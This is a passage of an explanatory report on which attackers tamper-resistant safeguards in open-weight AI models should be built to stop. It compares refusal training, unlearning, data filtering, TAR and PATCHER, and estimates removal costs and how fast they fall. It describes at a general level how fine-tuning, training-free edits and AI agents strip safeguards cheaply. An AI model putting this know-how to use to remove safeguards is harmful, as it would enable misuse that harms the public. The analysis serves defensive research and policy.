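# Which attackers tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight AI models should be designed to stop

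## Open-weight models, tampering and the tiers of attacker

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, also called weights, are numbers that a computer adjusts little by little during training on an enormous body of text or pictures, and they hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of them and a large enough computer can run the model. People often call such models "open source", but the term overstates what they get. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and much of the code, so outsiders can change the model but could not rebuild it.

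To release weights, a developer usually uploads them to a model hub, a site that hosts models for download, such as Hugging Face or Civitai. In the summer of 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks while outside security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and released a 320-billion-parameter version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under a licence with almost no restrictions. Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla count in which seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best private models by only several months. Most people download open-weight models for ordinary reasons,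 such as adapting a model to a minority language or keeping sensitive data on their own machines.

### What stops working after release

A developer that keeps the weights private runs the model on its own servers, so it can filter inputs and outputs, keep logs, close the accounts of people who misuse the service, and repair or withdraw the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain why each of these measures fails for open weights. A filter is a separate program, and someone running the model at home can leave it out. The developer can't monitor a copy on a private computer, because the copy sends it no traffic, and the user has no account to ban.

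Licence terms still apply to open-weight models, but users can ignore them. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose licence prohibited military use but whose models Chinese military researchers allegedly used anyway.

Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A hub can slow a model's spread by taking it down, but people who already have copies can keep them and upload them elsewhere. Many also upload derivative models, which are modified versions of a released model, and thousands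 of these were made specifically to answer requests the original would refuse.

External filters still have some value because they work on anyone who does not switch them off. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* acknowledges that users can trivially disable them, but recommends them as protection against accidental harm and unsophisticated people.

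### Safeguards inside the weights

Any sturdier safeguard has to be built into the weights. Developers can do this in three ways, which differ in what they leave for an attacker to find.

The most common safeguard is to train a finished model to refuse. The developer shows it many dangerous requests paired with refusals until it declines such requests by default, but the dangerous knowledge stays in the model. Jain and colleagues (2023) say this kind of late training adds a "wrapper" around abilities that hardly change, in a passage that *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses as an epigraph.

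Unlearning aims to remove a model's dangerous knowledge. The developer again starts from a finished model, but trains it so that dangerous material no longer produces usable patterns inside it. O'Brien and colleagues tested one of the stronger techniques and found that it blocked the unwanted answers well, but that further training brought them back, even when the training used ordinary encyclopedia text with no dangerous content.

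Pretraining data filtering means removing dangerous material from the data a model first learns from. O'Brien and colleagues trained several mid-sized language models from scratch on filtered data. Their stricter filter removed about one in twelve documents from the main training set. They used harmless proxy questions to test the models' knowledge of biological weapons. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects, and they withstood more than ten times as much hostile retraining as models with defences added after training.

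Filtering also has gaps. A filtered model can still find the answer in a scientific abstract that a user pastes into the prompt. Filtering also seems to work better for precise knowledge than for general tendencies such as abusive language, which a model can learn from almost any data. It can also be implemented ineffectively, as Casper and colleagues report happened with gpt-oss.

### Tampering and the measurement of resistance

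Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal workings to remove a safeguard or add a harmful ability. It differs from jailbreaking, in which the user leaves the model unchanged and looks for a prompt that gets past its refusals. The most studied form of tampering is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data. Other forms alter the weights without training, such as by deleting parts of the model, compressing it or merging it with another, or interfere with the computation while the model runs. *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for tampering attacks, counts an attack as successful only if it weakens the safeguards and leaves the model's general abilities largely intact, since a compliant model that can no longer reason is of little use. Tampering can also happen by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may weaken the model's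 refusals without intending to or noticing.

A tamper-resistant safeguard is one that designers build into a model's weights and intend to keep working when someone modifies the model. The difficulty is deciding how long it must last. Rosati and colleagues (2024) formalized this in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*. Let *f*(*t*) be the harmfulness of the model after an attacker has trained it for *t* steps, and let *φ* be the most harmfulness the defender will accept. A model has strong resistance if *f*(*t*) ≤ *φ* for every *t*. It has weak resistance if this holds only up to some number of steps, and the defender must then push that number beyond what the attacker can pay for.

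In practice, weak resistance is all that anyone can offer at present. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them "sufficiently onerous". The definition therefore has to specify the attacker, since a safeguard that costs $5,000 to remove could stop one person and barely affect another. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) also sets an upper limit, excluding any adversary who could spend a large fraction of the original training cost, because such an adversary could train a model without safeguards.

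This report uses "circumvention cost" to mean the total resources an attacker needs to recover a blocked ability to a useful degree. Researchers measure it in training steps (rounds of adjustment to the weights), tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word), dollars of computing and hours of expert work, and these units do not convert neatly into one another. O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models resisted tampering for 10,000 steps and some 300 million tokens, say this is not very much in absolute terms, because anyone equipped to run a hundred steps almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands more for little extra money. They suspect that the real obstacle is good training material. They drew their own data from harmless stand-in material on biology, chemistry and computer security. That material and its test questions had cost over $200,000 to make,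 and genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble. Nobody yet knows how much harmful ability a given amount of work on the data produces, so estimates of this part of the circumvention cost are mostly guesswork.

A different method of attack can also defeat a safeguard, even without a bigger budget. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four published defences, mainly for image models, by changing the harmful data, the training method or the model's starting state, one at a time. Protection fell substantially, and in many cases the defended model relearned the harmful ability nearly as well as an undefended one. A claim that a model resists a given number of training steps therefore applies only to the attack its designers tried, and an attacker with the same budget may succeed with a different approach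 while spending much less.

### Four tiers

If tamper resistance depends on the attacker, designers need a way to describe attackers. Attacker tiers rank them by skill, money and equipment. Four tiers are enough for most of the argument.

| Tier | Means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Can download and run a model but not modify one | A student who installs an image generator at home and types in requests |
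| Hobbyist modifier | Can modify a model with public tools and a small budget | A programmer who fine-tunes models on a gaming computer at weekends |
| Skilled group | A non-state group or expert individual with specialist knowledge and substantial money | A criminal gang that employs a machine-learning engineer |
| State programme | A government effort with its own experts, data and computing | A military laboratory able to train a large model for itself |

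The design target is the highest tier that a safeguard's designers want it to withstand.

A single ladder like this is coarse. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues for rating attackers separately on six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment, money (from under $1,000 to over $10 million) and time (from under a day to more than six months). Two of his invented cases show why. One is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone, has access to a university laboratory and is willing to spend months, but has under $1,000 and hardly any experience of AI beyond consumer products. The other is a group of five criminals who are good at building things with AI, have at least $50,000 and want a return within a week, but know little about their targets. Both could be called "moderately capable",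 but that label would not help anyone design a safeguard. The graduate fits the ladder poorly because he has a casual user's skill with AI and a specialist's skill in the laboratory.

Developers rarely describe attackers this exactly. Zhang reviewed the safety policies of twelve companies and found that they used phrases such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" without defining them. The most specific description came from Magic, which imagined a malicious attacker with three months, $1 million of computing and the ability of a talented computer-science undergraduate. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published no such description, although they are the ones who cannot correct a mistake after release.

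### Breaking a safeguard and doing the harm

The example of the microbiology graduate also shows that misuse involves two separate jobs, removing the safeguard and carrying out the harm. The first takes skill with AI, and what the second takes depends on the harm. When the harm is a sexual image of a real person, an attacker who gets past the safeguard has little left to do, because the model makes the image. When the harm is a biological weapon, the model only gives advice, and the attacker still needs materials, a laboratory and practical skills that people mostly learn through lab work. A hobbyist might remove a model's refusals in an evening and be no closer to having a weapon, while someone who could use the advice may not know how to get it from the model.

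Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with a model than with the means already available. It can be close to zero even after the attacker completely removes the model's safeguards. If the model never learned the virology, it will answer questions once its refusals are gone, but the answers will be unreliable. O'Brien and colleagues observe that if the missing facts are easy to find with a search engine, the attacker could have searched for them without the model.

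The tiers rank attackers by ability, not intent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than a hundred experts, expects that many users will lack either the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and focuses its concern on highly motivated users. A high tier doesn't indicate a desire to do serious damage, so estimating how many people at each tier have that desire requires separate evidence.

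Academic researchers are the clearest case. Many are capable enough to belong with the skilled groups, but they mean no harm. They regularly break safeguards because that is how they learn whether a safeguard works. Open models suit this research; Hall quotes a Cambridge doctoral student who says that companies' special-access schemes are much harder to enter for academics who study offensive uses. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists a series of published papers in which researchers break safeguards, including one by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of a large Llama model for under $200 of computing. Rosati and colleagues, who do similar research, warn that bad actors can copy the data and code that accompany such demonstrations.

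There are two main views about which attackers a developer should design safeguards to stop. On the floor-raising view, safeguards should mainly stop low-skill attackers, since they are numerous, modest obstacles deter them, and no known safeguard would hold against the best-equipped attackers anyway. On the catastrophe-first view, only resistance to attackers capable of mass harm matters, because one success by such an attacker could outweigh everything the others do. Both views assume that each attacker works alone, which is true only of a private break, where the attacker removes the safeguard and keeps the result to himself. In a published break, he shares the result or the method. Casual users can then download a modified model they could never have made, so a safeguard that stops only low-skill attackers may protect against them only until someone more skilled shares a copy. Published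 breaks are also a problem for the catastrophe-first view, because an attacker capable of mass harm no longer has to remove the safeguard himself if a hobbyist or professor who would never harm anyone may already have removed it.

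## What it costs to remove a safeguard, and how fast the cost falls

To decide which attackers to design against, a developer has to know what the available safeguards cost to remove. For safeguards that researchers have seriously attacked, the computing costs between a few cents and a few hundred dollars, which a hobbyist can afford. But these figures come mostly from small models and exclude the cost of collecting training material, which may be larger than the computing cost if the model never learned the dangerous subject.

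### Safeguards added after training

Refusal training is the easiest safeguard to undo. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful requests, each paired with a compliant answer, was enough to make a model produce harmful responses. Such fine-tuning takes a few steps at most.

In 2024 *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claimed the first large improvement on this, with a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). The idea is to rehearse the attack during training. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. The training program then fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, as an attacker would, and checks how much of the blocked ability has come back. It adjusts the original weights in the direction that would have left the attacked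 copy worse off, and repeats the cycle hundreds of times. In simplified notation, the program looks for weights *θ* that minimise

*a* · E[*L*(attack(*θ*))] + *b* · *R*(*θ*)

where *L* is low if the attacked copy still lacks the blocked ability, E averages over the simulated attacks, *R* rises if the model gets worse on harmless text, and *a* and *b* set the balance. Without *R* the problem would be trivial, because a model made of random noise resists tampering perfectly.

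The choice of *L* mattered a great deal. When the designers maximised the attacker's prediction error, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of the simulated attack, then fell back. When they instead maximised the attacked copy's uncertainty about the next word, the attacker made no progress at any point in the simulation. They tested the safeguard against up to 26 attacks, many of them not used in training, and reported resistance to hundreds of steps on a model with 8 billion parameters.

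Other groups have mostly failed to reproduce this. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparisons because it was expensive and delicate to run, and because two independent tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly. *TamperBench* tested the weights that TAR's designers had released, scoring harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly a model answers dangerous requests. TAR lowered the worst score after tampering by 0.12 but greatly reduced general ability. *TamperBench* also applied TAR to three models directly. TAR lowered the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one of them and did not improve it on the other two.

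Other methods did no better in the wider *TamperBench* results. *TamperBench* attacked 21 models in nine ways, tried 40 settings for each pairing, and discarded any result that lowered the model's general-ability score by more than a tenth. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. Larger models were no more resistant. In preliminary runs with 64 harmful examples, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93, against 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.86, against 0.81 for a smaller Qwen model.

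Some of these defences did hold against a deliberately weak attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. After tuning, one defence cut the score on an 8-billion-parameter model from 0.56 to 0.07. A company that fine-tunes a model on carelessly checked documents creates roughly the same conditions. The defence may therefore be worth having against accidents, but someone who wants to remove the safeguard will use a larger share of harmful data.

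Casper and colleagues reviewed this literature and concluded that designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while outside tests support resistance to only several hundred training steps. Part of that gap may come from the units, because a step usually processes a batch of examples. With batches of 16, ten thousand examples make about 600 steps. Outside testers also search harder for attack settings that work, which probably explains more of the gap.

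The newest defence of this type, PATCHER, is similar to TAR but takes less compute. It runs a long simulated attack, records how far and in what direction the attack moved the weights, and then trains the model to stay safe when the same shift is added to them. Each recorded shift is reused for many training steps, which makes it practical to simulate much longer attacks. In the main test, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of harmful requests that succeeded after tampering was 18%, against 56% for a model with ordinary safety training and 91% for one trained with TAR. PATCHER's designers ran these tests themselves, and they used TAR outside its original setting. The result also depends heavily on the attacker's training data. PATCHER gave almost no extra protection against a different set of harmful data, with a success rate on the same benchmark of 71%, against 76% for ordinary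 safety training.

Step counts can also make a safeguard look stronger than it is, because they measure only attacks that involve training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that models hardened against expensive fine-tuning remained vulnerable to cheaper changes that involve no training, because the models still contained the harmful knowledge.

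### Leaving the knowledge out

That last finding is the argument for filtering pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For comparison, they took an unfiltered model of the same design and applied circuit breaking, a defence that retrains a finished model so that dangerous topics scramble its internal activity. They also tested a reinforced version of this defence. Then they fine-tuned all the models on the same stand-in biology papers.

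The filtered models relearned some of the material, but even after all 10,000 steps they had learned less of it than the unfiltered model had at the start. The developer's filtering took under 1% of the computing used for training.

However, the knowledge the models had lost was fairly modest. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer about half the questions on a four-option test of biology relevant to weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so the researchers relied on subsets of questions that resist such tricks. Even so, the result does not show that a filtered model stays unable to help with a weapon, because the unfiltered model may not have been much help either.

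Circuit breaking also defends against an attack that filtering cannot stop, which is supplying the missing facts in the prompt. On 1,000 questions drawn from the abstracts of biology papers, it stopped models from using an abstract in the prompt. A model with both defences resisted more kinds of attack than a model with either alone. But every combination of these defences failed when the researchers first fine-tuned a model and then gave it the abstract.

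In 2025 the team played this down because such an attacker could do without the model. By autumn 2026 O'Brien had come to think that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, and he regretted that the paper had made it look better than it is. His reason was that models were no longer mainly a source of answers. He already knows how to program, for example, but agents that run his experiments around the clock still help him enormously. Similarly, a filtered model could help an attacker act on facts they already have. To prevent this, developers would have to stop a model from reasoning about a dangerous subject as well as from knowing about it, and no published method does that in a way that survives fine-tuning.

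### From steps to dollars

O'Brien and colleagues report that each of their long attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s (Nvidia data-centre processors), or 34 processor-hours. If an H200 rents for $3 to $6 an hour, each attack cost about $100 to $200.

Casper and colleagues estimate that attacks of thousands of steps take "minutes" and cost "tens of dollars". The two estimates are more consistent than they look. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, by the usual rule of thumb, so this attack needed about 13 billion billion. One H200 running at a respectable 40% of its top speed would finish in about nine hours, for $25 to $55. Finishing in minutes would take a few dozen processors in parallel, but the total cost would be about the same.

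$200 is a reasonable round figure for the cost of attacking the strongest safeguard with a published test at this scale. The filtered models withstood that attack, so full recovery by the same route must cost more. The figure also covers only one run, when a real attacker would probably need several to find good settings, and it excludes the attacker's time and the training material. But a smarter attacker might find a cheaper route than the one O'Brien and colleagues took.

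Refusal training stops only casual users. A hobbyist modifier may need a few evenings to remove defences such as TAR and PATCHER. A filtered model is a better obstacle to the hobbyist, because he can afford the computing but may not know which papers to train on or whether the resulting answers are right. A skilled group, more or less by definition, includes someone who knows these things, and it can easily afford a few hundred dollars. None of these methods is a serious obstacle to a state programme.

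### How fast the cost falls

A developer cannot strengthen a safeguard after release, while computing keeps getting cheaper. Suppose the developer wants removal to stay out of reach of an attacker with budget *B* for *t* years, and the cost of the attack falls by a factor *d* each year. The cost on the day of release, *C*, then has to satisfy

*C* > *B* · *d*^*t*

Estimates from the research group Epoch AI give two reference points for *d*. The computing a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. If both apply, the cost falls by a factor of about 4.2 a year.

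To stop an attacker with $10,000 for three years, a safeguard must cost about $27,000 to remove on release day if that cost falls by a factor of 1.4 each year (10,000 × 1.4³). If the cost falls by a factor of 4.2 each year, the safeguard must start at about $740,000. Today's best safeguard costs $200 to remove, so it falls short by a factor of about 140 in the first case and 3,700 in the second. For a group with $50,000, such as the five criminals in Zhang's example, the thresholds are five times higher.

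The two answers differ enough that the choice of rate matters, and the lower rate is probably more accurate for a model that people have already downloaded. The threefold figure describes how much less computing it takes to train a new model to a given standard. An attacker who fine-tunes an old model benefits from cheaper chips and better fine-tuning methods, but gains little from improvements in model design and pretraining. The higher rate fits an attacker who trains a new model instead. Neither rate is certain to hold, because progress in algorithms comes in jumps, and one large jump in fine-tuning efficiency could erase a safeguard's margin in a month.

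The formula also covers only the cost of computing. If an attacker must pay a biologist to assemble training material, the price of that work won't fall by a factor of 1.4 each year as chip prices do. For filtered models, that price is the most important unknown in the calculation. If the data cost $50,000, the $200 spent on computing would hardly matter, though AI systems that can collect and sort scientific papers might make the data cost negligible too.

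### Whether larger models cost more to break

The $200 figure belongs to a model of about 7 billion parameters, and the open-weight models that cause most concern are far larger. A simple way to extrapolate is a power law:

*C* = *C*₀ · (*N*/*N*₀)^*k*

Here *C*₀ is the known cost at size *N*₀, *N* is the size of the larger model, and *k* measures how quickly resistance grows with size. If *k* is 1, retraining a larger model takes the same number of tokens, and the computing needed per token rises in proportion to size. If *k* is below 1, the larger model relearns from fewer tokens, as one might expect, because larger models generally learn more from each example. If an attack always takes the same fraction of the original training computing, *k* is about 2, because developers who follow the standard recipe increase training data in proportion to the number of parameters.

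Removing the safeguard from a 7-billion-parameter model costs $200. A 700-billion-parameter model is 100 times larger, so for its removal cost to reach $27,000, 100^*k* must be about 137, which makes *k* about 1.07. To reach $740,000, *k* must be about 1.78. For a 70-billion-parameter model, *k* would have to be much higher, at 2.14 and 3.57 respectively, so scaling alone won't raise its removal cost to either figure. If *k* is exactly 1, removal from the 700-billion-parameter model would cost $20,000 on release day, and an attacker with $10,000 could afford it after about two years at the lower rate of decline, or six months at the higher.

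Until recently, little was known about *k*. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous field. Their best-known result is that when they removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, the largest models learned medicine only as well as if they had been trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. That figure measures how little medicine the filtered model knows before anyone tampers with it, which is a separate question from how hard an attack is. This deficit grows with model size, but in the tampering test, larger models needed *less* fine-tuning to catch up, as a share of their original training, which puts *k* below 2. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many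 tokens to recover as one treated with unlearning.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), published in November, has the most useful figures. Glarou and Jaggi also used medicine, and they supplemented filtering by taking one training step in the opposite direction on medical documents after every 50 ordinary steps. This made the model slightly worse at predicting those documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size. Multiplying tokens by parameters gives a rough measure of the compute required, and comparing the smallest models with the largest gives an estimate of *k*.

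| Safeguard | Tokens to recover, 113 million parameters | Tokens to recover, 1.03 billion parameters | Implied *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.13 million | 0.10 million | 0.9 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.17 million | 0.15 million | 0.9 |
| Filtering single tokens | 0.16 million | 0.23 million | 1.2 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 0.39 million | 2.09 million | 1.8 |

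For ordinary document filtering, which O'Brien and colleagues tested, *k* is below even the easier of the two requirements. Suppression during training gives a *k* of 1.8, almost exactly the harder requirement, but the cost of the attack starts very low. Bringing the largest suppressed model level took 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of its original training. By the six-operations rule, that would take one data-centre processor about half a minute and cost less than five cents. If *k* held at 1.8 up to 700 billion parameters, the attack would cost about $3,500, well below the $27,000 threshold.

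Document filtering resisted 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments but only 100,000 in Glarou and Jaggi's. The models differed in size and amount of training, but how each study defined recovery probably matters more. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it predicted the text of medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did, and a model can get much of the way there by picking up vocabulary and style. Answering expert questions is harder, and their own results support this, since the suppressed models still trailed the filtered ones on medical questions at the end of a much longer attack. The $3,500 could therefore be far too low as a price for usable knowledge.

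Any estimate for a model of 700 billion parameters is very shaky. Each tenfold error in *C*₀ changes the required *k* by 0.5, so if full recovery at 7 billion parameters costs $2,000, the requirements drop to about 0.57 and 1.28. The measured values of *k* come from models no larger than 1.03 billion parameters, with slightly different settings at the top size, so applying them at 700 billion means extrapolating nearly 700-fold. They also concern medicine, which may not behave like virology or hacking. *N* is ambiguous too, because many of the largest models use only a small part of their parameters for any one token, and an attacker pays mainly for the part in use. Suppression during pretraining looks like the most promising approach, and somebody should test it at 7 billion parameters before anyone relies on these values of *k*.

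### The price of a substitute

However well these methods scale, there is a ceiling on what they can achieve. An attacker wants an ability, and he has no reason to pay more to unlock it in one model than he would pay to get it elsewhere. His real cost is

min(cost of removing the safeguard, cost of the cheapest comparable unprotected model)

TAR's designers assumed an upper limit of a large fraction of the original training cost, but the real limit can be much lower. Someone who wants help in one narrow field doesn't need a general-purpose model and could train a smaller one on selected data.

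The ceiling on removal cost, which is the cost of training the model again, also falls over time, so even a safeguard that reached it would only delay attackers. The higher rate of decline applies here. If training costs $10 million today and the cost falls by a factor of 4.2 a year, an equivalent model would cost $100,000 to train after a little over three years and $10,000 after just under five. At the hardware rate alone, the same declines would take about 14 and 20 years.

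If another developer has released a model of similar ability with only refusal training, many attackers will download that one instead of trying to remove a stronger safeguard. A tamper-resistant safeguard therefore helps only to the extent that its model is more capable than the best model without one. That lead may be large for a developer well ahead of other open-weight releases, but it lasts only until a less careful competitor catches up. Substitutes are harder to find for narrow abilities that few models have, so developers of specialised biological models have more to gain from a strong safeguard than developers of general chatbots.

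### Buying the skill

The dollar figures so far apply to attackers who already know how to fine-tune a model. For most people, lacking that knowledge is a bigger obstacle than paying $200, and it is the main difference between a casual user and a hobbyist modifier. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, are making that knowledge less necessary.

*PostTrainBench* (2026) measures how well AI agents can train a language model on their own. Each agent gets a base model, one H100 processor and ten hours to improve the model at a particular task. The agent writes the code, finds the data, runs the training and checks the results. In the March 2026 results, the agents' models were still worse overall than the companies' own finished models, but sometimes beat them on narrow tasks. One agent trained a small Google model to score 89% on a test of using software tools,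 compared with 67% for Google's own version.

By November the gap had narrowed. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the combined benchmark from 4.5 to 36.5. The developer's finished version scores 44.8, so the agent achieved about four fifths of the professional team's improvement. The processor time for such a run costs tens of dollars, on top of the fee for the agent.

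These agents were doing legitimate work, and nobody asked them to remove a safeguard. Companies that run agents on their own servers can refuse such requests or close the account, but that protection is weaker for agents built on open-weight models. *AutoTrainess* (2026) tried both closed and open models in this role and found that a smaller one, with 35 billion parameters, did poorly. For now, an attacker who wants an unsupervised agent probably needs a large model and the hardware to run it, which costs more than the fine-tuning. But turning a raw model into a good assistant is much harder than undoing a refusal, so an agent that gets four fifths of the way to a good assistant could well be good enough to undo a refusal.

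If attackers can buy skill with AI, those who lack only that skill will benefit most. Inexperience with AI kept the microbiology graduate in Zhang's taxonomy from tampering with a model, but an agent could do the tampering for him, even on his small budget. He also knows which papers to train on, so a filtered model would delay him less than it would a gifted programmer who has never studied biology.

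## The argument for stopping low-skill attackers

On the floor-raising view, a safeguard can be worth building even if it stops only casual users and some hobbyists. Whether that is enough depends on who the attackers are and how much harm they do. The view rests on four premises:

1. Most people who would misuse a model have little skill.
2. Small obstacles make many of them give up.
3. The harms they cause are mostly small but add up to a large total.
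4. Developers can build a modest safeguard now.

If all four claims are true, a developer can prevent a lot of harm with few resources and without waiting for a safeguard that could stop a state programme.

### Adding up the harm

A developer can compare attacker tiers by estimating the harm each would cause in a year and adding the estimates:

*H* = Σ *nᵢ* · *pᵢ* · *hᵢ*

Here *nᵢ* is the number of attackers in tier *i* who try, *pᵢ* is the chance that any given one of them succeeds, and *hᵢ* is the harm from one success. Only harm that would not have happened without the model should count. A safeguard can lower *nᵢ* by discouraging people from trying, or *pᵢ* by making their attempts fail, but it has little effect on *hᵢ*.

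The table gives two invented cases. In one, people use a model to extort money from strangers online. In the other, they use it to start an epidemic.

| Tier | Extortion: attackers × chance × harm | Expected harm | Epidemic: attackers × chance × harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | 100,000 × 10% × $2,000 | $20 million | 1,000 × 1 in 10 million × $10 billion | $1 million |
| Hobbyist modifier | 2,000 × 20% × $5,000 | $2 million | 100 × 1 in 1 million × $10 billion | $1 million |
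| Skilled group | 20 × 50% × $500,000 | $5 million | 5 × 1 in 100 × $10 billion | $500 million |
| State programme | 2 × 90% × $1 million | $1.8 million | 1 × 1 in 1,000 × $10 billion | $10 million |
| Total | | $28.8 million | | $512 million |

Casual users account for 69% of the expected harm from extortion. Most of them fail, but there are 100,000 of them. In the epidemic case, five skilled groups account for 98%, although each has only a 1% chance of success.

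Suppose a modest safeguard prevents 60% of successes by casual users and 10% of those by hobbyists, and has no effect on anyone else. It would save $12.2 million in the extortion case and $0.7 million in the epidemic case. A safeguard that cut skilled groups' chance of starting an epidemic by one fortieth would save $12.5 million, slightly more than the modest safeguard saves on extortion. But if nobody can build that safeguard, the developer cannot reduce the $500 million loss expected from those groups, and that figure should not decide the design. A developer can therefore believe that catastrophe is the larger danger and still design the safeguard to stop casual users.

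The sum treats each attacker's chance as independent of everyone else's, which stops being true once someone shares a modified model.

### How much skill would-be misusers have

The market for "booters" shows that many people want to attack others but cannot do it themselves. Booters knock a website or a rival gamer offline for paying customers. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) puts the price at a few tens of dollars a month. Customers need no technical knowledge, and people who had it would have little reason to pay for the service. Criminals seem to be in a similar position with AI. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (June 2026) described criminals whose skill in using AI lagged behind their desire to use it.

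One objection is that a large pool of unskilled people with bad intentions may produce few serious attempts. The booter customers partly answer this, since they paid and launched attacks, but they were buying a finished service. An open-weight model leaves the user with more to do, so *n* should be smaller.

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, points out that a skilled, well-funded team can already get into any organisation it wants with traditional techniques. He uses this to argue for wider release of models, but it also supports designing safeguards to stop low-skill attackers. If experts could already break in without a model, much of its uplift should go to people who couldn't.

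That holds for a single break-in, but a team that can break into any company still has to do it one company at a time. In another essay, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe imagines criminals supervising teams of hacking agents "between trips to the coffee machine". AI would then help skilled attackers by letting them attack more companies, and a safeguard that stopped only beginners would not prevent that.

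### What small obstacles have achieved elsewhere

The premise about deterrence needs evidence that people give up when something becomes slightly harder. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that the cost of running a model can discourage malicious users, but does not measure how many. Better measurements of this effect come from other fields.

Some of the best evidence comes from suicide prevention. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, reported that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, as British suppliers removed carbon monoxide from household gas. Most people who lost access to this method therefore did not turn to another. Britain's 1998 limit on the size of paracetamol packs is a closer parallel to a modest safeguard, because it was easy to get around,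 whereas the change to household gas removed a method altogether. Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013), in *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths and liver transplant activity in England and Wales*, estimated that deaths from paracetamol poisoning over the following eleven years were 43% lower than they would otherwise have been. How much of the fall the limit caused is disputed. Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, found that deaths from several other drugs fell over the same period.

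Research on piracy shows that blocking one source does little when substitutes are easy to find. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compared three rounds of court-ordered blocking in Britain. When internet providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, users mostly moved to other pirate sites or got around the block, and legal viewing did not rise. When providers blocked 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014, piracy fell and the affected users used paid streaming services roughly 10% more.

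The booter market is closest to the misuse at issue here, because the customers were unskilled and wanted to harm someone. Collier and colleagues found that closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. An FBI operation in December 2018 that combined takedowns with arrests cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks. If attacks returned to their old level after those ten weeks, the operation prevented only about 6% of a year's attacks.

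In the extortion example, cutting casual users' successes by 43% would save $8.6 million a year, while cutting them by 6% would save about $1.3 million. The premise holds at either figure, but the safeguard is worth nearly seven times as much at the higher one.

Which figure is closer probably depends on the attacker's motive. A suicidal crisis often passes, so a delay of hours can save a life. Some misuse of AI is similarly impulsive, such as a teenager's decision to make a sexual image of a classmate. But someone who extorts money for a living will still want money tomorrow, and will try again. Extortionists also lack a legal way to get what they want, which pirates had.

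The piracy results apply most directly to AI safeguards, because they depend more on the availability of substitutes than on people's motives. Attackers can switch to another open-weight model if one is safeguarded, much as users can switch to another pirate site if one is blocked. The argument for raising the skill needed to misuse models is therefore strongest when most developers of leading open-weight models adopt similar safeguards.

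### Whether small harms add up

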